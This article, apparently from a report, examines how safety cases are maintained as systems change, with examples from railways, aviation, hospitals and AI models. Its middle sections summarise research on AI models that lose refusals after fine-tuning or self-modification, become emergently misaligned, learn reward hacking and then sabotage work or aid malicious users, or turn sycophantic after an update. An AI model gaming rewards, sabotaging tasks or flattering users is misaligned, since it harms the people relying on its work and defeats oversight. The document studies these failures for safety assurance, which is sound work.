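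The damaged reactor argument still holds fairly well because it has a safety margin and two kinds of evidence. The analysis could be wrong by more than 2 seconds and the goal would still be met, a margin Kelly and McDermid compare to a car's crumple zone. The second kind of evidence helps only if it doesn't share the weakness of the first.

They name several kinds of challenge that can start the process:

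- Regulators add a requirement, as they did after a thrust reverser deployed in flight on a Lauda Air jet.
- Engineers change the design, perhaps because a part has become obsolete.
- The owner wants to run the system for longer than planned, as happened with Britain's Magnox reactors.
- Operating data contradict a predicted failure rate.
- Operators behave differently as they become familiar with the system, or use it outside its intended limits.

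### The train alarm

Their example of changed operator behaviour is a buzzer in British train cabs that warns the driver about a signal at danger. The safety argument depends, perhaps implicitly, on drivers paying attention to the buzzer. If it sounds more often than necessary, drivers may learn to cancel it by reflex and carry on. An assumption of the safety case is then false, although no equipment has changed.

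Kelly and McDermid use the alarm to illustrate only the first step, but the rest can be worked through with invented details. Suppose the top goal is that trains rarely collide after passing a danger signal. A supporting goal is that drivers brake when the buzzer sounds. The evidence is tests of the buzzer and trials in which drivers braked after 99% of warnings. The engineers assume that drivers on ordinary duty respond like the drivers in the trials.

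The problem is hard to recognise because nothing has broken and nobody has requested a change. The railway has to look for it, for instance by checking data recorders for warnings that drivers cancelled within half a second without braking. The engineers then put a cross on the assumption about drivers. If nobody wrote that assumption down, they first have to add a box for it.

From there the challenge spreads to the braking goal and all the evidence below it. The engineers can confirm that the buzzer tests are still valid, because the buzzer still works, but they can't do the same for the trials. If drivers now brake after only 80% of warnings, they ignore 20 in 100 instead of 1 in 100, and the collision goal has lost its support.

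A regulator would be very unlikely to let the railway weaken that goal. The railway could restrict the context by lowering speeds near signals, or it could remove needless alarms, retrain drivers or fit automatic brakes. Each repair may damage another part of the argument. The railway might remove an alarm that matters, and sudden automatic braking could injure standing passengers.

If the railway chooses automatic brakes, the engineers replace the braking goal with the claim that the train stops whether or not the driver responds, and they use brake tests as evidence. They no longer have to assume that drivers are attentive, but they now have to assume that nobody switches the automatic brakes off.

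### A retrained model and its reviewer

The same steps apply when a developer retrains a coding model whose work a person reviews. With the earlier figures for residual harm, an error rate of 1% and a catch rate of 90%, the top goal could be that at most 0.10% of the model's actions do harm. Tests of the model support the error rate, and a trial in which reviewers looked for planted errors supports the catch rate. The model's version number is context for the whole argument.

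Engineers can recognise retraining more easily than a change in drivers' habits, provided that the developer announces it. They cross out the old version number in the safety case, and this challenges both the branch that rests on tests of the model and the branch that rests on the trial of the reviewers. A developer would naturally repeat the tests, but could more easily forget the trial because the reviewers have not changed. The trial also needs repeating, because it used errors typical of the old model and the new one may make different errors.

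Suppose the new tests put the error rate at 0.25%. As in the earlier example, a catch rate of 60% is enough to keep residual harm at 0.10%, so the engineers can weaken the claim about reviewers without weakening the top goal. They still need evidence for the 60%, so they plant 100 errors of the kind the new model makes. If reviewers catch 70 of them, the engineers can be 95% confident that the true catch rate is above 60%, but 65 would not be enough. This calculation assumes that the 0.25% is exact and that the planted errors are a fair sample of real ones.

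The trial's planted errors make the queue longer, and in Turan's simulation long queues exhausted the reviewer. Reviewers who know about the trial may also pay more attention than they normally would.

The engineers then rebuild the argument with the new version number, the two new figures and links to the new evidence. The figure for the reviewers' catch rate may soon be out of date, because their attention could keep falling after the trial ends. The safety case therefore also needs a way to measure that rate during normal work.

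### How much of this software can do

In *Safety Case Maintenance*, Cârlan, Gallina and Soima reviewed 65 papers from 2000 to 2020 that describe 26 automated or partly automated approaches to maintaining safety cases. Most of the approaches overestimate the impact of a change, so engineers have to review many parts of the safety case that the change has not affected. The few that avoid these false alarms handle only particular types of change or system. Fifteen of the 26 find the parts that a change affects directly but leave the engineer to trace those it affects indirectly.

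Only two approaches quantify the impact. One recalculates failure rates, but only for hardware, and the other's developers did not explain how their calculation works. Nine approaches give no guidance on repairing the argument. Engineers in industry still did all the work by hand, which Cârlan and colleagues describe as expensive and prone to error.

None of the 26 approaches handles a change in a contextual assumption, such as the one about train drivers. Such changes are already the hardest to notice, and an engineer has to check by hand every part of the argument that depends on the changed assumption.

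Too many false alarms could also affect engineers the way the buzzer affects drivers. An engineer who has cleared fifty harmless warnings about a safety case may clear the next one without reading it.

Another approach is to regenerate the argument. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) describe software they wrote that rebuilds part of a GSN diagram whenever the results of a probabilistic check change. Engineers still have to link the results of a second checking tool by hand. The full plan also covers monitoring in operation and later modifications, but so far the team has built only the design stage and applied it to an example robot that inspects nuclear stores. The software keeps the diagram consistent with the mathematical model of the robot, but someone still has to find out whether the real robot's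 sensors behave as the model assumes.

### Measuring claims in operation

Engineers traditionally treated a safety case's argument as finished once a regulator had approved it. According to *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023), they believed that an argument that needed changing later had been invalid from the start. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposed that engineers expect such changes instead. In a dynamic safety case, they link data from operation to specific parts of the argument and decide in advance how to respond if the data contradict a claim.

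The link is usually a safety performance indicator, a quantity measured in operation that shows whether a specific safety claim still holds. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, requires each indicator to have a threshold, and the claim is false if the measurement crosses it. *Lagging* indicators count harm or failures that have already happened, such as accidents. *Leading* indicators, such as the share of buzzers that drivers cancel without braking, give earlier warning. In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy choose what to measure by asking what could prove each claim in the argument wrong.

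Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, show how indicators could reveal organisational drift, in which working practice slowly moves away from what the safety assessment assumed. In their example, an aircraft steers itself along a wet runway at dusk, using a neural network that estimates its position from camera images. A safety mechanism is meant to disconnect the network when its estimates go wrong, and it works in 24 of 32 flight tests.

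The operator then wants to clear the runway faster, so it lets the aircraft stray further before the mechanism acts. By the original standard, the mechanism fails in 4 of the next 10 runs. Adding these runs to the earlier tests gives a success rate of (24 + 6)/(32 + 10), or 71.4%. The runs also raise the estimate of how often runway markings are hard to see. Together, these changes increase the estimated chance of leaving the side of the runway from 1.6 to 2.4 per 100,000 taxi runs.

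That is about 1.5 times the approved risk, but it falls in the same broad category on the engineers' risk chart, so the increase could easily go unnoticed. When the operator also delays emergency braking, the estimate reaches 24 per 100,000, or 15 times the approved risk. The operator has then exceeded the limit, even if no aircraft has ever left the runway. The calculation works only if the operator keeps counting failures by the original standard. If it relaxes the definition of failure along with the mechanism, the figures will no longer show the drift.

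All of this data is invented, and ten runs are too few to show much. Denney and Pai's indicator for the mechanism allows at most two failures in ten runs. A mechanism that still worked exactly 75% of the time would exceed that limit in 47% of ten-run samples. An operator with so little data would often mistake bad luck for drift, and might then start to ignore the indicator.

Some researchers want to update confidence in a claim while the system is running. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) does this for software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before use, the detector found 2,334 of 2,440 cones. In operation, a monitor checks ten camera frames at a time and counts a frame as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones.

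For each group of frames, the monitor divides its opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With *r* good frames and *s* violations, these are

*r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2) and 2/(*r* + *s* + 2).

Eight good frames and two violations give 67% belief, 17% disbelief and 17% uncertainty. The method then combines this opinion with the existing confidence in the detector. Good frames raise confidence gradually, but violations carry an extra penalty that lowers it at once. Because of this penalty, the result is no longer an ordinary probability that the claim is true.

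Herd and colleagues ran the method only in a driving simulator, which gave the monitor the position of every cone. A real car doesn't have that information. A second sensor or a human reviewer could supply some of it, but the monitor would miss whatever they missed.

NASA had earlier examined such methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* and found little evidence that any would give trustworthy results in practice. Their inventors usually supported them with an example that gave a plausible answer, rather than with an experiment or a study of past systems. The later traffic-cone simulation is also an example of this kind.

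An indicator is useful only if someone responds to it sensibly. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) considers automated trucks that must not drive in heavy snow. An indicator tracks how often the trucks fail to recognise heavy snow. If the rate passes a set threshold, engineers look for the cause, and may then adjust the threshold, change the sensors or restrict where the trucks drive. The paper expects many early violations to lead only to new assumptions and thresholds. That is reasonable when the first threshold was a guess, but a company that raises the threshold after every violation is accepting drift as a matter of policy.

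Aviation has long used safety performance indicators, and engineers in many industries already collect data on failures. Using such data to keep a safety case's argument up to date is still unproven. Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* that practical applications of dynamic safety cases "remain scarce", and they are now trying the idea on robots that work beside people.

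### Fixed dates and triggers

Nuclear operators in many countries review the whole safety case at fixed intervals, usually every ten years. In these periodic safety reviews, they compare the plant with current standards and examine how its equipment has aged and how its staff run it. Between reviews, they assess modifications as they make them. Kelly and McDermid quote a British nuclear principle that any routine test the safety case relies on must go into the maintenance schedule.

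Other reviews start when something happens, such as a software release, an accident or a violated indicator. These suit systems that change often. A model updated monthly would go through 120 versions between reviews held ten years apart. But triggers work only for changes that somebody notices. Train drivers come to ignore a buzzer gradually, so no single event prompts a review.

A review on a fixed date can catch such slow changes, though perhaps late. If an assumption fails at a random moment and only the ten-year review would reveal it, the failure goes unnoticed for five years on average. With a fixed date, nobody has to convince a manager that something is wrong before a review can happen.

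How often to review an assumption depends on how quickly it can fail and how much margin it has. In the example of the retrained model, reviewers caught 70% of errors and needed to catch 60%. If their catch rate could fall by two percentage points a month, it could reach 60% in five months, so an annual review would come too late. Herd and colleagues suggest automatically increasing the uncertainty attached to a claim as its evidence ages. If a company postponed a review, its confidence in the claim would then fall even if nothing had gone wrong.

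### Do safety cases reduce harm?

This upkeep is worthwhile only if safety cases help prevent accidents, and there is little evidence on whether they do. The best-known critic is Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. Her main objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A team whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to collect evidence that it is. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, considers it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case without such bias.

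The bias can also affect maintenance, because the engineer who decides which flagged boxes are unaffected by an update often works for the company that wants to release it. Kelly and McDermid recommend writing down the reasons for those decisions, which at least allows an outsider to check them.

On a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson (2014) argued that a required process avoids the problem, because a company that must follow set steps can't choose which evidence to present. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson replied that fixed rules have a similar weakness, since they amount to a promise that anyone who follows them will be safe. He added that rules for offshore oil and gas could not have kept up with changes in technology. His reply is stronger for adaptive systems, where nobody yet knows which fixed steps would be enough.

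Wilkinson's main answer to confirmation bias is a regulator who challenges the safety case rigorously. He helped to build the British and Australian offshore regimes, so he knows them well but is hardly neutral. His answer also depends on a strong regulator, and *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists reliance on the regulatory culture among the standard criticisms of safety cases. Other remedies focus on the people who write the safety case. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, offers a method meant to counter the bias, and Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that his inquiry into the loss of an RAF Nimrod had proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases".

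The two sides also disagree about accident records. Leveson wrote in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson objects that she gave no source and that North Sea data don't support her claim. But the statistics he points to begin in the late 1990s, several years after the British offshore regime started, so they can't show how accident rates changed when it began.

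Wilkinson also cites a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that safety cases had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically. But the review covered perceived benefits, and Wilkinson agrees with Leveson that few rigorous studies exist.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reach a similar verdict in *Safety Cases*, although they develop safety case methods themselves. They call the evidence for the value of safety cases weak and describe reports from successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. Better evidence is hard to get because serious accidents are too rare to compare easily, companies seldom share their safety cases, and few would pay to assess the same system twice by different methods. The authors want to know whether companies would prevent more harm by spending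 the same money on something else, though they don't conclude that safety cases are useless.

They also suggest that safety cases may work mainly because writing them forces engineers to understand their systems. If so, a tool that updates the argument automatically could make the document more accurate but leave engineers knowing less about the system.

Habli and colleagues outline a study comparing three ways to justify aircraft software: a GSN safety case, a detailed log of hazards, and the standard records of how the software was developed. Researchers would assess how well engineers understood the hazards, then count the safety events the software caused over five years of operation. One of their hypotheses is that a more rigorous argument would make little difference for a conventional wheel-braking system but would reduce these events for an aircraft that taxis by itself. The study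 would be expensive, and a model updated monthly would change 60 times before the results were available.

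## Measured changes in AI models after approval

The upkeep a safety case needs depends on how often and how badly ordinary changes break the properties it relies on. Some researchers study this by altering a model and repeating its safety tests. Others examine the records of systems that hospitals and companies already use.

An experiment shows clearly what caused a change, because researchers alter one thing and keep a copy of the original model for comparison. But they usually choose alterations they expect to do damage, so their results can't provide a value for *q* in the earlier arithmetic, the chance that a routine update breaks a safety property. Field records come from routine use, but many things change at once, so the cause is often uncertain.

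### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Companies that use a general model often fine-tune it on examples of their own work. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues tested whether this weakens a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on public collections of everyday instructions, then gave both models 330 harmful requests. After training on one of these collections, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to over 30% of the requests, up from about 5%. For the Llama model, the share rose from under 1% to about 16%. Mixing safety examples into the training data reduced these increases but did not eliminate them.

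A 2024 follow-up by Qi and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning weakens refusals because safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, such as "I cannot help with that". If fine-tuning makes a model more likely to open with "Sure", it tends to comply with the rest of the request. Penalising changes to those opening words during fine-tuning preserved more of the refusals.

Both 2023 models are long out of date, but the same concern led Anthropic to exclude most newly fine-tuned models from its assessment of Opus 4.

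### Emergent misalignment

Qi's fine-tuned models became too willing to do what users asked. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a different problem. Training a model on one narrow task made it behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. They then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some in favour of AI enslaving humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

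Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the requests said it was for a security class. The effect therefore seems to depend on what the examples imply about the writer's intentions, as well as on the code.

A company might well fine-tune a model on its own flawed code, but few have data in which every example hides a vulnerability. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, an Anthropic study from November 2025, came closer to normal practice. The researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on tasks from the company's real training programme. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. Standard safety training on chat-style prompts repaired its behaviour in chat tests, so a developer who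 repeated only those tests would have passed it, but the misalignment persisted when the model worked as an agent.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) comes closest to a null result. Only 2 of 12 open models became consistently misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, and both were DeepSeek or Qwen models with more than 200 billion parameters. The models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance. For models that customers can fine-tune only through a company's interface, a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment.

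This is encouraging for developers who test a model at several points during training, but less so for developers of very large models, since misalignment tended to be worse in bigger ones (a correlation of 0.67). But size can't be the whole explanation. After training on risky financial data, the much smaller Llama-3.3-70B went from 0% misaligned answers to 40.7%, according to *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026).

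Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules and found no strong run that was better aligned and fitted the training data equally well. This is compatible with the success of early stopping, because a model fits the data less closely when its training is stopped early. A developer who insists on the last few per cent of task performance may not be able to use early stopping.

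Some of the disagreement about how common the effect is may come from how researchers measure it. Usually another model grades each answer, and answers below some score count as misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which changing the judge or the threshold shifted the results substantially, even though the answers were identical. The usual score also doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. The paper's new benchmark therefore measures eight kinds of bad behaviour and compares each harmful training set with a matched harmless one.

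The damage is also uneven. Zhang and colleagues found that a narrowly trained model could do much worse on some questions than on others. Suppose a model gives bad answers 40% of the time on two of eight topics and never on the rest. Its average is 10%, but a short re-test covering only the other six topics would miss the problem. Testers may be able to choose better questions, because the original model's internal activity on a question partly predicted how well the fine-tuned model would answer it.

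*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied the text about AI in four models' initial training data, which made some of the models misaligned much less often. All four still became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful data sets, so a good score before an update was no evidence that the model would keep it.

Repairs have worked better than prevention in some of these experiments. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to bring an emergently misaligned model back into line. Another method, activation steering, leaves the weights alone and adjusts the model's internal activity as it runs. For the Llama model trained on financial data, it produced these results:

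| Measure | Original model | After fine-tuning | With steering (two versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 0.0% | 40.7% | 24.2% and 20.8% |
| Honesty test score | 56.3% | 46.2% | 79.4% and 74.6% |

The repaired model did better than the original on the honesty test, but it still gave misaligned answers more than a fifth of the time. A company that re-tested only the property it meant to repair would have thought the repair was complete.

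Researchers don't agree on why narrow training spreads in this way. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, some attribute it to a "misaligned persona" latent in the model, others to the intent that the data imply, and others to the training process. The cause affects what developers should monitor. If a persona is responsible, they could look for it in the model's internal activity after every update. If overtraining is responsible, watching the training run would be more useful.

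### Agents that change themselves

People schedule fine-tuning, but an agent can also change through its own work. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), by Shao and colleagues, calls harmful changes of this kind "misevolution" and looks for them in an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow.

An agent's memory can change its behavior without an attacker or further training. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes agents that store interactions that earned good feedback and later retrieve those that resemble their current task. A customer-service agent whose refunds earned high ratings, for example, might start to offer them to people who only wanted information. It would have learned the wrong rule from interactions that were each successful.

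Shao and colleagues tested a coding agent built on a large Qwen model. It refused over 99% of requests for harmful programs before it built up a memory of its own work, but only about 54% afterwards. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules restored only some of the refusals.

A self-training agent generates its own practice tasks or data and updates its weights on the results. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) cites experiments in which such agents, after self-training, carried out harmful instructions they had previously refused. The survey describes this as catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned earlier. A model could lose its refusals even if the new data contained no harmful examples, as happened in Qi's experiments with everyday instructions.

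Tools that an agent writes for itself raise a different problem, because a tool can be safe for its original task and unsafe for the next one. Suppose an agent writes a small program that uploads a file and creates a public link to it. The program works well for a poster, but if the agent later reuses it for a payroll file, it publishes everyone's salary. Testing the program only on posters would not reveal this problem.

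How easily an operator can undo these changes depends on where they are stored. If only the memory has changed, deleting it returns the agent to the state that assessors tested, but also erases everything useful the agent had learned. Removing a tool works the same way. To undo self-training, the operator needs a copy of the old weights. In every case, someone must first notice the change, and laboratory tests can't show how long that would take in normal use.

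### Chatbots that changed in service

Most of the evidence on chatbots in normal use comes from outside tests and the companies' own accounts. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. The model's accuracy in judging whether certain numbers were prime fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Many people took this as proof that OpenAI had made the model worse.

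Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, objected that every number in the test was prime. A model that switched from nearly always answering "prime" to nearly always answering "not prime" would produce this result without losing any ability. In a revised test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would give, partly because the June version was less likely to follow the instruction to reason step by step.

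The same study found that the share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which was often otherwise sound. A change in behaviour can break a safety guarantee even when, as the critics rightly said, it is not a loss of ability. Software that ran GPT-4's answers without editing them would have stopped working in June.

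According to OpenAI, the version of GPT-4o that it finished releasing on April 25, 2025 turned out to be sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, published on May 2, OpenAI said it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers as a training signal. OpenAI thought this had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

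OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead, a decision it later called wrong.

The trial was poorly suited to finding this fault because it relied on ratings, and people tend to like flattery. Ratings had helped to cause the problem, so more of them were unlikely to reveal it. OpenAI has since said it will let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good. Its accounts give no figure for how sycophantic the model had become, so outsiders cannot compare the size of the change with the changes measured in the experiments.

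A chatbot's safeguards can also weaken within a single conversation, even though the model itself doesn't change. In *Helping People When They Need It Most* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable as a conversation grew. It said ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that broke its own rules.

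Each answer a model gives depends on the whole conversation so far, which after hundreds of messages may look very different from the short exchanges common in tests. A claim based on single questions therefore does not extend to long conversations, even on the day of release. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that an updated GPT-5 stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations that the company chose for their difficulty. This is much better evidence about long conversations, although it comes from OpenAI's own tests.

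### Hospital models and the patients they meet

Hospitals usually learn what happened to their patients, so they can check whether a model's predictions came true. The US Veterans Health Administration uses a model called CAN to predict which patients are likely to be hospitalized or die within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied one fixed version of CAN to the records of 7.2 million veterans. They focused mainly on the 10% of patients with the highest scores, whom the health service treats as high-risk.

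| Measure | Scores from 2016 | Scores from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who went into hospital or died within 90 days | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Share of those patients whom the model had flagged | about 48% | about 48% |
| Accuracy over all patients | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| Share of flagged patients who went into hospital or died | 18.3% | 14.3% |

The model's positive predictive value fell, which corresponds to about 18,000 extra false alarms in a year. Accuracy did not show the problem because it counts the large majority of patients who are correctly left unflagged. The extra false alarms were also offset by a drop in missed patients, since fewer patients went into hospital or died.

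Nearly all of the decline in positive predictive value came from a change in patients' outcomes, and the model's ability to rank patients hardly changed. The health service always flags the top tenth, so when fewer patients go into hospital, more of those flagged must be false alarms. Even if the model had kept finding exactly the same share of the patients who were admitted, the drop in the admission rate from 3.8% to 3.0% would have lowered the positive predictive value from 18.3% to about 14.5%.

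Most of the change came with the Covid-19 pandemic, and Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018. Quarantine can reduce hospital admissions even if people are just as ill, so some of the extra "false alarms" may have been patients who would have gone into hospital in a normal year. Nineteen of the model's inputs also shifted, including the use of telehealth and office visits. But when the researchers rebuilt the model without the inputs they suspected of causing the drift, the drift was no smaller.

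The decline still mattered to anyone who relied on the high-risk label. The health service tracks the share of high-risk veterans who receive palliative care, which relieves the symptoms of serious illness. From 2018 to 2020, this share stayed between 2.6% and 2.9%, while the proportion of false alarms among those who received the care rose from 61% to 69%.

### When retraining helps

The obvious remedy for drift is to retrain the model on recent patients. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a long-term study by Xu and colleagues (2025) of models that predict acute kidney injury in hospital patients. The drift was uneven, and updating the models could improve their performance.

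Two simulations on past emergency-department records give a better idea of how often to retrain. Both test models that predict which patients will need a hospital bed, and both score them by AUROC, a standard measure of ranking. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who was admitted than to one who was not.

*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* reports that the model's score fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024 without updates, but only from 0.851 to 0.838 with weekly retraining. Retraining made a larger difference to the error in daily bed numbers, which rose from 2.73 to 10.6 without it and fell from 2.47 to 1.78 with it. Monthly retraining did about as well as weekly.

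The other simulation, *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, covered 2018 to 2023. The fixed model's AUROC was slightly higher over those years (0.875) than in training (0.860), but its average daily error in predicting the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42. It still ranked patients well, but its predictions no longer added up to the right number of beds. Retraining every six months raised the AUROC to 0.893, and retraining every three months brought no further improvement.

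So frequent retraining has limited benefits, at least for these models, and every retrained version needs testing again. Retraining can also do harm once doctors act on the predictions. Suppose a model correctly warns that a patient may die, and the doctors save her. Her record now shows signs of danger followed by survival. A model retrained on many such records will underestimate the risk those signs indicate.

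Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this in 2023 with data from 130,000 critical-care admissions. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* reports that after one round of retraining, a model that predicts deaths lost 9 to 39% of its specificity, which is its ability to avoid flagging patients who are not in danger. The researchers held the share of deaths that the model caught at 90%, so the lower specificity meant more false alarms. This was a simulation, and nobody had acted on the model's predictions.

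### Updates and recalls of medical devices

Regulators' records cover many more products but contain less detail about each. *The absence of full lifecycle risk management for AI-based medical devices in radiology* (Li and colleagues, 2026) examined AI radiology devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 44.9% of the devices had received software updates. Some adverse events and recalls were linked to software defects, but the records only partly connect events to software versions. Change after approval is therefore common, but it is unclear from this figure how many updates altered the AI model itself or whether they made the devices safer.

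*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker and colleagues, 2025) reported that 43 of the 903 AI devices on the FDA's list, or 4.8%, had been recalled by August 2024. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) analysed these cases. Radiology Business, in *AI-enabled devices lacking validation data prior to FDA clearance*, gave a higher count of 60 of 950 devices, with 182 recalls between them. That count appears to come from *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025).

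Neither percentage is a rate of drift. An FDA recall can be a correction as well as a withdrawal, and the fault may be in the hardware. In Ren and colleagues' data, devices that combine software with equipment had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone. A device without a recall is also not known to be safe, because many of the 903 devices were recent and half of the recalls came after more than 458 days.

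Ren and colleagues also looked for earlier warnings in an American database of adverse events and in safety notices from 18 European countries. Misuse or unexpected use was the most common problem, reported for 12 of the 43 recalled devices. Their data show only that the problem was reported for devices that were also recalled, which does not establish their claim that such problems "most often triggered recalls". For 22 of the 43, neither source contained any report, so an operator who waited for public reports before checking a device would often have checked too late.

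Devices with a published clinical study were recalled less often than devices without one (2.6% against 7.8%). This is weak support for thorough testing before approval, because companies may run more studies on some kinds of device than on others. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for other features, devices with no information about a study had 1.39 times the recall risk of devices with one, but the plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, so the risk may not have differed.

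### Detecting drift without the right answers

Waiting for recalls is a poor way to find drift, and many operators don't learn the correct answers soon enough to calculate an error rate. They can instead watch for changes in the model's inputs, its outputs, and how often people accept its answers. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested all three methods on past chest X-rays at two British hospital trusts, using two commercial AI tools. Several of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, whose platform runs the monitor.

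To check the inputs, the software turns each X-ray into a list of numbers that describe the image, and counts the image as an outlier if its list is further from the average than a set threshold. Most of the outliers had image quality problems that staff could correct. But Luis and colleagues set the threshold near the 90th percentile of the distances in the collection being checked, so a little under a tenth of any collection would exceed it. The method can therefore pick out unusual images, but it does not show whether the collection as a whole has changed.

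For the outputs, the monitor keeps a running score for each finding, such as a collapsed lung. It first estimates how likely the AI is to report the finding, given the patient's age and sex. If that probability is *p*, the usual score for detecting a doubling of the odds changes by

ln(2/(1 + *p*)) after a positive result, and −ln(1 + *p*) after a negative one,

and never goes below zero. With *p* = 10%, a positive result adds 0.60 and a negative one subtracts 0.10. While the AI behaves as expected, the score tends to fall back to zero. If the odds of a positive result double, it rises by about 0.03 per scan on average. With an alarm limit of 4, a figure chosen here for illustration, the monitor would need about 130 scans to raise the alarm.

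Luis and colleagues set the limit on each chart to give a false alarm about 5% of the time. A tool that reports 20 findings needs 40 charts to detect both increases and decreases, and about two of them would raise a false alarm even if nothing had changed. In the trial, the outputs of both tools stayed mostly stable. These results come from only one of the two trusts, because the platform deleted its raw data after 30 days and the researchers collected the other trust's data too late. A real operator investigating a slow change would have had the same problem.

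Four readers at each trust accepted or rejected the AI's answers in ten sessions over three months. Agreement with the AI stayed level at one trust and rose at the other. Luis and colleagues took the rise as a sign of growing automation bias, but it could also mean that the readers had learned when the AI was right. Agreement alone can't distinguish these explanations. Controlled trials are needed to test whether clinicians notice when a model has become worse.

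All three methods can miss a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers, the part of the error bound that an operator cannot estimate from unlabelled cases. The veterans' model, for example, flagged a tenth of patients and gave an average risk of 3.7% in both 2016 and 2020, so monitoring its outputs would have revealed almost no change, although the real rate had meanwhile fallen to 3.0%. Monitoring its inputs would have raised an alarm about telehealth and office visits, but removing the suspect inputs did not reduce the drift.

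Collecting some correct answers is often the better solution, and a fairly small sample can be enough to detect common errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall in positive predictive value from 18.3% to 14.3%, an auditor would need the outcomes of about 700 flagged patients, out of more than half a million each year. Rare harms are much harder to detect this way. If one in 10,000 of an AI agent's actions were harmful, a careful check of 700 random actions would have a 93% chance of finding no harmful ones.

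## Laboratory experiments on people monitoring reliable automation

Small samples usually miss rare harms, so a company may ask a person to watch everything instead. Since the Second World War, psychologists have studied how well people do this, mostly with tasks far simpler than reviewing an AI agent's code.

### Watching for a signal that seldom comes

During the Second World War, British aircrew on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and had strong reasons to pay attention, but they missed more blips the longer they watched, according to *Workload Transition*, a report on how crews cope with sudden demands. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to find out why.

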